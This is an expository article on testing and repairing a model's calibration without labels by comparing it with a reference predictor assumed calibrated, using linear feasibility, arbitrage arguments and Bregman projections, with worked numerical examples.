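# Checking and repairing a model's calibration without labels, using a reference predictor

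## What calibration is, and why a model's outputs alone cannot reveal it

Calibration is a property of probabilistic predictions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which she gives 20%, and so on for every probability she uses. The idea developed in meteorology, and researchers now apply it to any system that attaches probabilities to its predictions, including language models.

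Checking calibration normally requires a record of what happened. To check 70% forecasts of rain, for example, someone counts how many of the days with that forecast were wet. Often that record doesn't exist, or isn't available yet. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that some checking and repair is still possible if one is willing to assume that a second predictor is calibrated.

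### Reports and losses

A report is a predictor's output for one case. It can be a single probability (70% rain), a full distribution over several outcomes, or an answer with a confidence ("C", 80%). A predictor is calibrated if, among all cases with the same report, outcomes occur with the reported frequencies. Calibration describes groups of cases, so one dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts this way. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low.

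When a predictor gives a single answer with a confidence, calibration means that, for example, its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This is much weaker than calibration of the full distribution, because it ignores the probabilities of the options the predictor did not choose.

A loss turns a report and an outcome into a penalty. For yes/no events, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a report of 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. (Some definitions add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.) Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. For a report of 0.7, log loss is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. For a report of 0, it is infinite if the event happens.

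Both losses are proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the report equals the true probability. They are also strictly proper, because every other report has a higher expected penalty. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Reporting an overconfident 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25 and the expected log loss from 0.61 to 0.76. Absolute error isn't proper. For the same event, its expected value is 0.42 at a report of 0.7 and 0.30 at a report of 1, so a forecaster who wanted a low penalty would report 1 instead of the true probability.

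Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration directly. One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Silva Filho and colleagues work through 30 classifications with three possible answers each:

| Cases in bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
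|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.21. Nearly all of it comes from the two middle bins, where the classifier is overconfident.

ECE is probably the most popular measure of calibration, but a tiny change in predictions can change it greatly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always "yes" and one whose outcome is always "no". A predictor that reports a 50% chance of "yes" for both is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. If it instead reports 50.1% for the first and 49.9% for the second, both predictions improve slightly, but ECE without bins jumps to 0.499 because each case now forms its own group. With bins, ECE in this example is either 0 or almost 0.5, depending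 on whether the number of bins is odd or even. ECE should therefore be reported alongside a proper loss.

### Calibrated but useless, accurate but miscalibrated

There is another reason to keep a proper loss in view. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between a rainy day and a dry one, and compare forecasters:

| Report on rainy days | Report on dry days | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
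|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The forecaster who gives 75% and 25% is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of her 75% days, yet her Brier score is a quarter of his, and lower scores are better.

The columns add up because the Brier score always splits into these two parts. Consider the group of days with report q, and let r be the share of them on which it rained. The average of (q − y)² over those days is (q − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is the squared gap between the report and the observed frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which does not depend on the number the forecaster reports. Averaging over all groups, weighted by size, gives squared calibration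 error plus refinement. Refinement is low when the reports separate wet days from dry days well.

A finer split, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy, gives a minimum standard for a useful forecast. Its Brier score should be lower than the score from always reporting the average frequency, and the 75%/25% forecaster easily meets this standard.

Replacing each report with the frequency observed for it repairs calibration, because it reduces the calibration term to zero and leaves refinement unchanged. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, changing those forecasts to 40% lowers the average Brier score on those days by 0.09. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is calibrated if and only if no remapping of its reports lowers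 its expected loss. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split from squared error to strictly proper losses in general, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version for sequences of forecasts. In a ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a log loss of 1.12 consists of 0.29 for calibration and 0.83 for refinement.

Real models can also combine higher accuracy with worse calibration. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Redux, Kong and colleagues measured 71% accuracy and an ECE of 0.25 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Before instruction tuning, the model had 65% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

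Training on a proper loss sometimes prevents miscalibration, but not always. Błasiok and colleagues give a small example with logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss. In their data, the true probability is 0 on the left, one half in the middle and 1 on the right. A smooth curve can't follow those steps, and the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated.

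### Repair with labels, and where labels run out

A label is a recorded outcome. Given labelled cases that the model did not train on, we can repair its calibration by fitting a map from old reports to new ones. Binning, a practical version of the recipe above, divides the reports into, say, ten intervals and replaces every report in an interval with the frequency observed there. It can correct any pattern of error, but ten bins leave only ten possible reports, so some cases that used to get different reports now get the same one, which reduces refinement.

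Isotonic regression chooses the intervals from the data and never maps a higher old report to a lower new one. If three neighbouring groups of equal size have observed frequencies of 30%, 50% and 40%, the method pools the last two at 45%. It can produce reports of exactly 0 or 1, which incur infinite log loss if wrong, so practitioners usually clip them.

Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds (the logarithm of q/(1 − q)) by a single fitted number, the temperature. A temperature of 2, for example, turns 90% into 75%. Because the method has only one parameter, it needs little data and is hard to overfit. It also leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. But it can't correct a wrong yes/no report of 50%, which stays at 50% at every temperature.

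All of this assumes we have labels, but labels can be missing, for example because the outcome is still in the future. Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2030 before 2030, so researchers are interested in proxies. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) studies one such proxy, the logical consistency of a model's forecasts.

In other settings the outcome can be known, but labelling it costs money. Kong and colleagues mention highly specialised domains, where only experts can label, and the annotation of social media in real time. Cheaper labels can be too unreliable to determine the calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) constructs a case with one annotator whose error rates are unknown, in which the same data fit a true calibration error of either 1/8 or 5/32. Collecting more labels from that annotator wouldn't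 show which is correct.

Labels may also be missing because a model has moved to a new domain. For example, a hospital with thousands of labelled cases for a diagnostic model may pass the model to a second hospital that has none. The old labels are evidence about the new patients only under some assumption about what has stayed the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) makes this point about accuracy. The same old labels and unlabelled new inputs imply one error rate if only the mix of inputs has changed, and can imply a different one if only the frequency of the outcomes has changed, so no estimate is right in general without an assumption about the kind of change.

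### Why one model's reports can never refute it

Without labels, no statistic computed from a model's reports alone can reveal miscalibration, however many reports there are. This is true even if a suspicious number of them are near 99%.

A model's outputs alone cannot reveal whether it is calibrated. The argument relies on a construction that Gopalan and Hu use to explain what calibration means. We keep the cases and the model's reported probabilities, but draw each case's outcome at random with the reported probability. Among all cases with a report of 0.7, the event then happens 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other report, so the model is calibrated in this simulated world. It is even the best possible predictor there.

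In a second world, the cases and reports are the same, but the event never happens. The model is then badly miscalibrated, unless it always reported 0. The two worlds differ only in their outcomes, which the tester doesn't have. Any test receives the same input in both worlds, so it raises an alarm equally often in both, and in the first world every alarm is false.

Collecting more unlabelled reports doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. Among the cases where it reports 0.7, the true frequency could be anything from 0 to 1, whether we have ten reports or a million. Reports near 0 or 1 aren't evidence of overconfidence either, since 99% is the right report for some easy questions.

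Outside knowledge can still reveal miscalibration. If a doctor knows that 2% of patients have a disease and a model's reports average 20%, something is wrong with the model. But her 2% is itself a second predictor, one that gives every patient the same probability, and she is assuming that it's calibrated. Logic can also supply outside knowledge. The coin construction assumes that the outcomes of different cases can vary separately, and sometimes they can't. A model that gives 70% to every claim and 70% to its negation is miscalibrated whatever happens, because exactly half of those claims and negations are true.

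### What a second predictor adds

Two predictors can disagree and both be calibrated. As Gopalan and Hu point out, one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

Kong and colleagues give an example in which two predictors really do conflict. Both estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The first reports 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, while the second always reports 50%. A calibrated predictor's average report must equal the overall frequency of the event. The first predictor's reports average 40% and the second's average 50%, so we can tell without seeing any outcomes that at least one predictor is miscalibrated.

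The coin construction, which protects any single predictor, fails here. Draw the outcomes from the first predictor's reports and the event happens 40% of the time, so the reports of 50% are wrong. Draw them from the second predictor's reports and the event happens half the time in both groups, so 10% and 70% are wrong. No other way of drawing them can rescue both. (Two predictors are "mutually calibrated" if some distribution of outcomes would make both calibrated at once; these two are not.)

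A contradiction doesn't show which predictor is miscalibrated, so we have to trust one of them. The reference predictor is the one whose calibration we take as given, and the primary predictor is the one we check and repair. The primary is typically the more accurate of the two. With language models, it is often a post-trained model, and the reference is the base model it came from. For the reason just given, the reference's own unlabelled reports can't support the assumption that it is calibrated, so that assumption has to rest on prior knowledge or a small labelled sample. A lack of contradiction doesn't show that the primary is calibrated either, because a reference that is an exact copy of the primary will never contradict it.

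Even if the reference is more trustworthy, replacing the primary with it can make predictions worse, because the reference may sort cases badly. Suppose the investments in the first group in fact double 15% of the time and those in the second group 85%. A reference that always predicts 50% is then perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. The primary's predictions of 10% and 70% are miscalibrated but score 0.14 (lower is better). Dropping the primary would discard most of the available information about these investments.

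So the aim is to keep the primary and correct its numbers. In the task Kong and colleagues set, a learner runs both predictors on unlabelled cases, records the pairs of reports, and uses only these pairs to learn a map that turns each primary report into a new one. The map must not raise the expected proper loss under any distribution of outcomes that fits the recorded pairs and makes the reference calibrated, and it must lower the loss under at least one such distribution. The map takes only the primary's output, so nobody needs to run the reference again after the map is learned. The map can change the numbers the primary gives to its groups of cases but can't sort the cases any better, so any reduction in loss must come from the calibration term.

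## How to test whether two sets of predictions contradict each other

In the investment example, comparing two averages was enough to expose a contradiction. But predictors can contradict each other even when their averages agree, so we need a test that uses all the pairs of reports.

Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if some distribution of outcomes, not necessarily the true one, fits the observed pairs of reports and makes both predictors calibrated.

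### The test as a set of equations

For a yes/no event, we sort the unlabelled cases into cells, one for each combination of a reference report a and a primary report b. Let p(a, b) be the cell's share of all cases, which we can find by counting. For now, we assume there are enough cases to ignore sampling error. Let x(a, b) be the frequency of the event within the cell. We know only that it lies between 0 and 1.

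If the reference is calibrated, the events in all the cells where it reports 20% must add up to 20% of those cases. This gives one equation for every reference report a:

sum over b of p(a, b) · x(a, b) = a · p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of cases in which the reference reports a. Calibration of the primary gives a matching equation for every primary report b:

sum over a of p(a, b) · x(a, b) = b · p(b)

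The predictors are mutually calibrated exactly when some choice of the x's, all between 0 and 1, satisfies every equation. This is a linear feasibility problem, and standard software will either find a solution or prove that none exists. If each predictor uses 100 different reports, the problem has at most 10,000 unknowns and 200 equations, which is small for such software.

The investment example has only two cells, because the reference always reports 50%. The primary's equations set the frequency to 0.1 in one cell and 0.7 in the other. The reference's equation requires the average of these two frequencies to be 0.5, but it is 0.4, so the equations have no solution.

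With more than two possible outcomes, each cell has an unknown probability for every outcome, and each report supplies one equation per outcome. The test also works when predictors give only an answer and a confidence. If the reference reports "A" with 60% confidence, calibration means that A is right in 60% of those cases and that no other option is right more often. These conditions are still linear. Suppose the reference reports "A, 60%" and the primary reports "B, 70%" on every question in one group, and neither predictor uses that report anywhere else. The predictions contradict each other, because the probabilities of A and B in that group would add up to 130%. An answer with a confidence contains less information than a full distribution, so this version of the test is easier to pass.

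We can also merge neighbouring reports if some cells contain too few cases. For example, we can group the primary's reports of 70%, 71% and 72% and replace each with the group's average. A calibrated primary stays calibrated after this change, so merging can hide a contradiction but can't create one. Comparing the overall averages is the extreme case, where all the reports are in one group.

### A contradiction that the averages hide

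Suppose both predictors report either 20% or 80%, each half the time, and differ on a share m of all cases. Half of these disagreements go one way and half the other, so the cells have these shares:

| | Primary reports 20% | Primary reports 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Reference reports 20% | (1 − m)/2 | m/2 |
| Reference reports 80% | m/2 | (1 − m)/2 |

The two predictors can't both be calibrated if they disagree too often. Comparing their average predictions will never reveal a problem, because both average 50%.

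To see why, consider the cell where the reference predicts 20% and the primary predicts 80%. It contains a share m/2 of all cases, each of which ends in either "yes" or "no". The reference predicts 20% in half of all cases. If it's calibrated, the "yes" outcomes among them make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all cases, so the "yes" outcomes in the cell make up at most 0.1. The primary predicts 80% in half of all cases, so if it's calibrated, the "no" outcomes in the cell also make up at most 0.1 of all cases. If both are calibrated, the cell therefore contains at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of all cases, which means m/2 is at most 0.2 and m is at most 0.4.

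Any m up to 0.4 is possible. Let the event happen in half of the cases where the predictors disagree, in a share x of the cases where both report 20%, and in a share 1 − x of the cases where both report 80%. The reference's 20% reports are then calibrated if

(1 − m) · x + m · 0.5 = 0.2

which gives x = (0.2 − m/2)/(1 − m). By symmetry, this x also satisfies the other three equations. It is at least 0 exactly when m is at most 0.4. At m = 0.3, x is about 0.07. At m = 0.4, it is 0, so the event never happens when both predictors report 20% and always happens when both report 80%. More disagreement than this would require a negative frequency.

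### Inequalities for yes/no events

For yes/no events, we can replace the equations with a list of inequalities. Choose any set A of reference reports and any set B of primary reports. Let Y(A) be the share of all cases in which the reference's report is in A and the event happens, if the reference is calibrated. We can compute it without outcomes by adding up a · p(a) over the reports in A. Define Y(B) in the same way for the primary. The two predictors are mutually calibrated if and only if, for every choice of A and B,

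−P(not A, B) ≤ Y(A) − Y(B) ≤ P(A, not B)

P(A, not B) is the share of cases in which the reference's report is in A and the primary's is not in B. P(not A, B) is the share in which the reference's report is not in A and the primary's is in B.

Mutually calibrated predictors must satisfy these inequalities. Any event that counts towards Y(A) but not towards Y(B) must fall in a case where the reference's report is in A and the primary's is outside B, so Y(A) − Y(B) can't exceed the number of such cases. The lower limit follows in the same way.

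The inequalities are also sufficient, though this is less obvious. We can picture the events as water flowing through pipes. Each reference report a supplies a · p(a), and each primary report b must receive b · p(b). The pipe between them can carry at most p(a, b), because a cell can't contain more events than cases. A flow that uses all the supply and meets all the demand is a solution to our equations. The max-flow min-cut theorem, a standard result about networks, guarantees such a flow if total supply equals total demand and there is no bottleneck. The inequalities in which A and B both contain every report make the totals equal, and the rest rule out every bottleneck.

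In the disagreement example, let A contain only the reference's 80% report and B only the primary's 20% report. Then Y(A) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and Y(B) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The difference of 0.3 can't exceed the share of cases where both predictors report 80%, which is (1 − m)/2. This again gives m ≤ 0.4.

The inequalities are useful for small examples and for showing which reports conflict. But their number grows quickly. With ten different reports from each predictor, there are about a million ways to choose A and B, so it's easier to solve the equations.

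These conditions are older than the work on repairing predictors. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) studied how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who have different information. Part of that problem is determining which joint distributions of expert opinions are coherent. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2021) showed that the 1995 answer is equivalent to a quantitative version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem from economics.

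### Betting against both predictors

In economic terms, a contradiction between two predictors is an opportunity for a sure profit. Kong and colleagues explain this with contracts for the investment example, which we can describe as tickets that pay $1 if the investment doubles in value.

Imagine one person who believes every report of the reference and another who believes every report of the primary. For the first person, a ticket is always worth 50 cents. For the second, it is worth 10 cents in half of the cases and 70 cents in the other half. An arbitrageur (someone who profits from price differences without taking a risk) buys a ticket from the primary's believer in every case and sells one to the reference's believer:

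| Primary's report | Buys for | Sells for | Profit if it doubles | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 70% | $0.70 | $0.50 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The ticket the arbitrageur bought covers any payment she owes on the ticket she sold, so the outcome doesn't affect her. The two groups are equally common, so she earns 10 cents per case on average. At these prices, each believer expects to break even, so Kong and colleagues add a small bonus to each contract to make both believers expect a gain. The bonuses cost the arbitrageur the same amount whatever happens, and she still makes a sure profit if that amount is below 10 cents.

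In the disagreement example, she can sell a ticket for 80 cents to the believer in any predictor that reports 80%, and buy one for 20 cents from the believer in any predictor that reports 20%. When the predictors disagree, she buys at 20 cents, sells at 80 cents and keeps 60 cents. When they agree, she loses at most 40 cents. This happens if she sells two tickets for 80 cents each and the event occurs, or buys two for 20 cents each and it doesn't. Her average profit is therefore at least

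0.6 · m − 0.4 · (1 − m) = m − 0.4

This is positive exactly when m is above 0.4, which is the threshold we found by counting outcomes.

A sure profit proves miscalibration only if each contract depends solely on the report of the predictor whose believer signs it. In the earlier example, two calibrated forecasters give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. An arbitrageur who saw both forecasts and traded only on days like this could buy at 30 cents, sell at 60 cents and make a sure profit. That wouldn't show that either forecaster was miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% needn't match how often it rains on days chosen by looking at another forecast.

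Economists reached a similar conclusion about trade between people with different information. Aumann showed in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities (a "common prior") can't "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that risk-averse traders with a common prior can't profit in equilibrium from trading on private information (a "no-trade theorem"). Roughly, this is because the other side's willingness to trade is evidence that the deal is bad.

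If some distribution of reports and outcomes makes both predictors calibrated, we can treat it as a common prior. Each report is then the probability that someone with this prior would assign to the event after seeing only that report. So two predictors are mutually calibrated exactly when their reports could have come from a common prior.

By the no-trade theorem, a common prior rules out sure profits. To test predictors, we also need the converse, that a sure profit exists whenever there is no common prior. Arieli and colleagues prove a characterisation of this kind for yes/no events and any number of people. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, sketches a proof of both directions from classical no-trade results when there are finitely many possible reports, and extends the result to more than two outcomes.

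The converse follows from a general fact about linear equations and inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, we can always multiply each one by a suitable number and add the results to get something impossible, such as 0 ≥ 0.1. In our problem, those multipliers are the numbers of tickets to buy or sell at each report. The software that finds no solution can therefore also produce a set of contracts that exploits the contradiction.

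### How large is the contradiction?

Kong and colleagues also measure the size of a contradiction, not just whether one exists, with a quantity they call MinECE. For a yes/no event, each way of filling in the outcomes that fits the observed pairs of reports gives each predictor an error, which is the average absolute gap between its reports and the resulting frequencies. MinECE is the smallest possible sum of the two predictors' errors. It is 0 exactly when the predictors are mutually calibrated.

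In the investment example, let r be the fraction of all cases in which the investment doubles. The reference's error is |0.5 − r|, and the primary's is at least |0.4 − r|. The two errors always add up to at least 0.1, and some outcomes give exactly 0.1, such as when r = 0.45 and each predictor has an error of 0.05. MinECE is therefore 0.1. If the reference is calibrated, r must be 0.5, so the primary's error is at least 0.1. In general, a calibrated reference has zero error, so the primary's error must be at least MinECE.

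In spite of its name, MinECE isn't directly comparable with the ECE figures that researchers usually publish for language models. Those use bins and look only at the confidence in the chosen answer. MinECE uses each original report as its own group and compares full distributions. (With more than two outcomes, the gap between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.)

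Sure profits give another measure of size. Let Arb be the largest average profit that an arbitrageur can guarantee, whatever the outcomes, if no single contract may pay more than $1 in either direction. Without some limit she could multiply her profit indefinitely by raising the stakes. Each contract must also be fair according to the predictor's own report. Kong and colleagues prove that

MinECE ≤ Arb ≤ 2 · MinECE

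We can check this in the investment example, where the largest net payment on any contract is the 90 cents that the arbitrageur gains when her 10-cent ticket pays out. She can therefore multiply all her stakes by 1/0.9 before reaching the limit, which raises her sure profit from 10 cents to about 11. No other contracts do better, so Arb is about 0.11, just above the MinECE of 0.1. In the disagreement example with m = 0.6, MinECE is 0.2. The ticket contracts guarantee a profit of 20 cents, and their largest net payment is 80 cents, so Arb is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

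The factor of 2 comes from the limit on payments. When the report is 50%, a fair contract transfers 50 cents per ticket whatever the outcome, so the limit allows two tickets. When the report is close to 0% or 100%, one of the two possible payments is nearly $1 per ticket, so the limit allows little more than one ticket. The same calibration error can therefore be worth up to twice as much to the arbitrageur at some reports as at others.

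### What the reference reveals about the primary's true frequencies

If we trust the reference, we can also find which true frequencies are possible for the primary's reports, in addition to the size of the contradiction. We keep the reference's equations and drop the primary's. We call an outcome distribution admissible if it matches the observed pairs of reports and makes the reference calibrated. Each admissible distribution implies a true frequency for every primary report, and the reference-compatible set contains all the combinations of frequencies implied this way. The two predictors are mutually calibrated exactly when the primary's own reports belong to this set.

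The set is never empty, because we can always draw each outcome from the reference's report and ignore the primary's, which makes the reference calibrated. The set is also convex. If two combinations of frequencies belong to it, so does every mixture of them, because we can mix the outcome distributions behind them. The repair that Kong and colleagues propose relies on convexity when it moves the primary to the closest point of the set.

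In the investment example, the reference's only equation requires the true frequencies behind the 10% and 70% reports to average 50%, so the set contains every pair of frequencies that adds up to 100%. The primary's two reports can't both be correct, but either one could be. The 10% would be correct if the investments with a 70% report really double 90% of the time, and the 70% would be correct if those with a 10% report really double 30% of the time.

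The disagreement example gives tighter bounds. Each reported value covers half of all cases, so we measure everything as a share of one such half. Where the primary reports 20%, the reference reports 20% in a share 1 − m of the cases and 80% in a share m. We can bound the number of events in each of these two cells and add the bounds.

- **Both predictors report 20%.** The reference's 20% reports contain 0.2 events in total. At most m of these can fall where the primary reports 80%, because that cell has size m. So our cell contains at least 0.2 − m events (or 0, if this is negative) and at most 0.2.
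- **The reference reports 80% and the primary 20%.** The reference's 80% reports contain 0.8 events in total. At most 1 − m of these can fall where both predictors report 80%. So our cell contains at least 0.8 − (1 − m) = m − 0.2 events (or 0, if this is negative) and at most m, which is its size.

The two lower limits add up to |m − 0.2|, because 0.2 − m and m − 0.2 are never both positive. The upper limits add up to m + 0.2. Both lower limits can hold at once, and so can both upper limits, since the reference's 20% and 80% reports involve separate cells. For m up to 0.8, the true frequency behind the primary's 20% reports can therefore be anything from |m − 0.2| to m + 0.2. (Above 0.8, the upper limit falls again, because the cell where both report 20% becomes too small to contain 0.2 events.)

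The event happens in half of all cases, so the frequency behind the primary's 80% reports is always 1 minus the frequency behind its 20% reports. The last column below shows the possible range of the primary's calibration error, meaning the average absolute gap between its reports and the true frequencies:

| Share of disagreements (m) | True frequency behind 20% | True frequency behind 80% | Primary's calibration error |
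|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

With m = 0.6, we know without any labels that events happen at least 40% of the time when the primary predicts 20%, and at most 60% of the time when it predicts 80%. Unlike in the investment example, each prediction is wrong on its own. The primary's calibration error is at least 0.2, which equals MinECE. The problem is worse at m = 0.8, where the event happens more often when the primary predicts 20% than when it predicts 80%.

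The same linear program gives the bounds for other sets of reports. We minimise and then maximise the frequency behind one primary report, subject to the reference's equations. Because this bounds each frequency separately, the bounds can allow combinations of frequencies that are outside the reference-compatible set. In the table, for example, the frequencies behind 20% and 80% can't both be at the top of their ranges when m is above 0.

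Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. At m = 0.3 the predictors are mutually calibrated, and the primary may well be calibrated too. But the true frequency of the event could also be 50% whichever of its two reports the primary gives, in which case the reports contain no information about the event. Only at m = 0 can we use the reference to determine whether the primary is calibrated, because the primary's reports are then identical to reports we already trust.

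How much we learn from a pass depends on how informative the reference is. Suppose the primary reports 10% in half of the cases and 90% in the other half, while a calibrated reference always reports 50%. Both average 50%, and a constant reference allows no further check, so the pair passes. The pair would pass even if the event happened in 90% of the cases where the primary reported 10% and in 10% of the cases where it reported 90%.

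## How to correct the primary model, and what is guaranteed

If the reference is calibrated, the true frequencies behind the primary's reports lie somewhere in the reference-compatible set, so if the primary's reports lie outside the set, they must be wrong. Kong and colleagues replace them with the closest point in the set, and prove that this lowers the expected loss wherever in the set the true frequencies lie.

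### The set of possible frequencies

To build the set, we keep the reference's equations from the test for contradictions and drop the primary's. Each choice of cell frequencies x(a, b) between 0 and 1 that satisfies them implies a frequency behind every primary report b:

t(b) = [sum over a of p(a, b) · x(a, b)] / p(b)

Here p(a, b) is again the cell's share of all cases, and p(b) is the share in which the primary reports b. The reference-compatible set contains every list of t's we can produce this way.

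As shown above, the set is never empty and is convex. It is also closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, because the conditions on the x's use only "≤" and "=" and keep every x between 0 and 1. If it were not closed, there might be no closest point. For example, no probability strictly above 50% is the closest to 40%, because we can always find a closer one, such as 50.01% instead of 50.1%.

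Convexity matters more. Suppose we knew that the investments with a 10% report either all double or all fail, and that those with a 70% report do the opposite. The set would consist of two points, 0%/100% and 100%/0%. The primary's 10%/70% is closer to 0%/100%, but if we changed the reports to 0%/100% and the truth was 100%/0%, the Brier score would rise from 0.65 to 1. A convex set containing those two points also contains everything between them, and we'll see below why this makes it safe to move to the closest point in the set.

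The frequencies in the set must be those behind the primary's original reports. Requiring only that the new reports be mutually calibrated with the reference is a weaker condition when a map gives two old reports the same new value. In the disagreement example with m = 0.9, the true frequency is between 70% and 90% when the primary reports 20%, and between 10% and 30% when it reports 80%. A map that changes every report to 50% is mutually calibrated with the reference, because both average 50%, but 50% can't be the true frequency behind either original report. Including this map would make the set non-convex, because 60%/40% lies between 50%/50% and 70%/30% but still wouldn't qualify.

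### Measuring distance by the loss

To find the closest point, we need a measure of distance, and every proper loss defines one. Suppose the true frequency is t and we report q. The Bregman divergence D(t, q) is the extra expected loss from reporting q instead of t. It is 0 when q = t and, if the loss is strictly proper, positive for every other q.

For the Brier score, D(t, q) = (t − q)², the squared gap from the decomposition in the first section. For log loss,

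D(t, q) = t · ln(t/q) + (1 − t) · ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))

which is also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike squared distance, it isn't symmetric. Reporting 10% when the truth is 50% costs 0.51, while reporting 50% when the truth is 10% costs 0.37.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives a useful picture of this, which we can restate for losses. The graph shows the lowest achievable expected loss against the true frequency t. For the Brier score this is t(1 − t), a curve that rises from 0 to 0.25 and falls back to 0. The expected loss of a fixed report q is a straight line that touches the curve at t = q and lies above it everywhere else. The divergence is the height of the line above the curve. For a report of 40% and a true frequency of 70%, the line is at 0.30 and the curve is at 0.21, so the report's expected loss is 0.09 above the lowest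 achievable.

The projection is the list of frequencies h(b) in the reference-compatible set that minimises

sum over b of p(b) · D(h(b), b)

We consider all the truths that are possible if the reference is calibrated, and find the one under which the primary's loss from miscalibration is smallest. We then report the frequencies that would be correct under that truth. Only one list of frequencies achieves this minimum, because the divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. For the Brier score, this means minimising a quadratic function subject to linear conditions, which standard software can do routinely.

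Every point in the set is mutually calibrated with the reference, but the other points aren't safe choices. In the disagreement example with m = 0.6, the set runs from 40%/60% to 80%/20%. If we replaced the primary's 20%/80% with 80%/20% and the truth was 40%/60%, the Brier score would rise by 0.12.

### The theorem

Theorem 3.3 of Kong and colleagues concerns strictly proper losses that are differentiable, which roughly means that the curve of lowest expected loss has no corners. The Brier score qualifies. So does log loss, provided that no report is exactly 0 or 1, where the slope of the curve is infinite. Let the guaranteed gain be the minimum value of the sum above, that is, the average divergence between the projection and the primary's reports. Then:

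- Replacing each primary report b with h(b) lowers the expected loss by at least the guaranteed gain, under every admissible outcome distribution.
- Under at least one admissible distribution, the loss falls by exactly this amount.
- The guaranteed gain is positive if the two predictors aren't mutually calibrated. If they are, it is 0, and no other map can improve the primary without the risk of making it worse.

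The proof compares three lists, each with one number per primary report. P contains the primary's reports, H contains the projection, and T contains the true frequencies. D(T, P) is the average divergence between T and P, weighted by how often each report occurs.

**The fall in loss is a difference between two divergences.** The primary's expected loss is the loss of a predictor that reports the true frequencies, plus D(T, P). The repaired predictor's expected loss is the same quantity plus D(T, H). The common part is the refinement term from the decomposition of the Brier score, or its equivalent for other losses. It cancels, so

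fall in loss = D(T, P) − D(T, H)

We can't compute either divergence because we don't know T. But we do know that T belongs to the reference-compatible set.

**The truth is closer to the projection than to the primary.** This is where we need convexity. For the Brier score, we can expand the square for each report and take the average, which gives

D(T, P) = D(T, H) + D(H, P) + 2C

where C is the weighted average of (h − b)(t − h). We want to show that C isn't negative. Suppose we start at H and move a small fraction ε of the way towards T. The set is convex, so we stay inside it. Our squared distance from P is now

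D(H, P) + 2εC + ε² · D(T, H)

If C were negative, this would be smaller than D(H, P) for a small enough ε, and we would have found a point of the set closer to P than H is. But H is the closest point, so C is at least 0. Therefore

D(T, P) ≥ D(T, H) + D(H, P)

Mathematicians call this the generalised Pythagorean inequality. The points P, H and T form a triangle whose angle at H is at least a right angle, so the square of the side opposite H is at least the sum of the squares of the other two.

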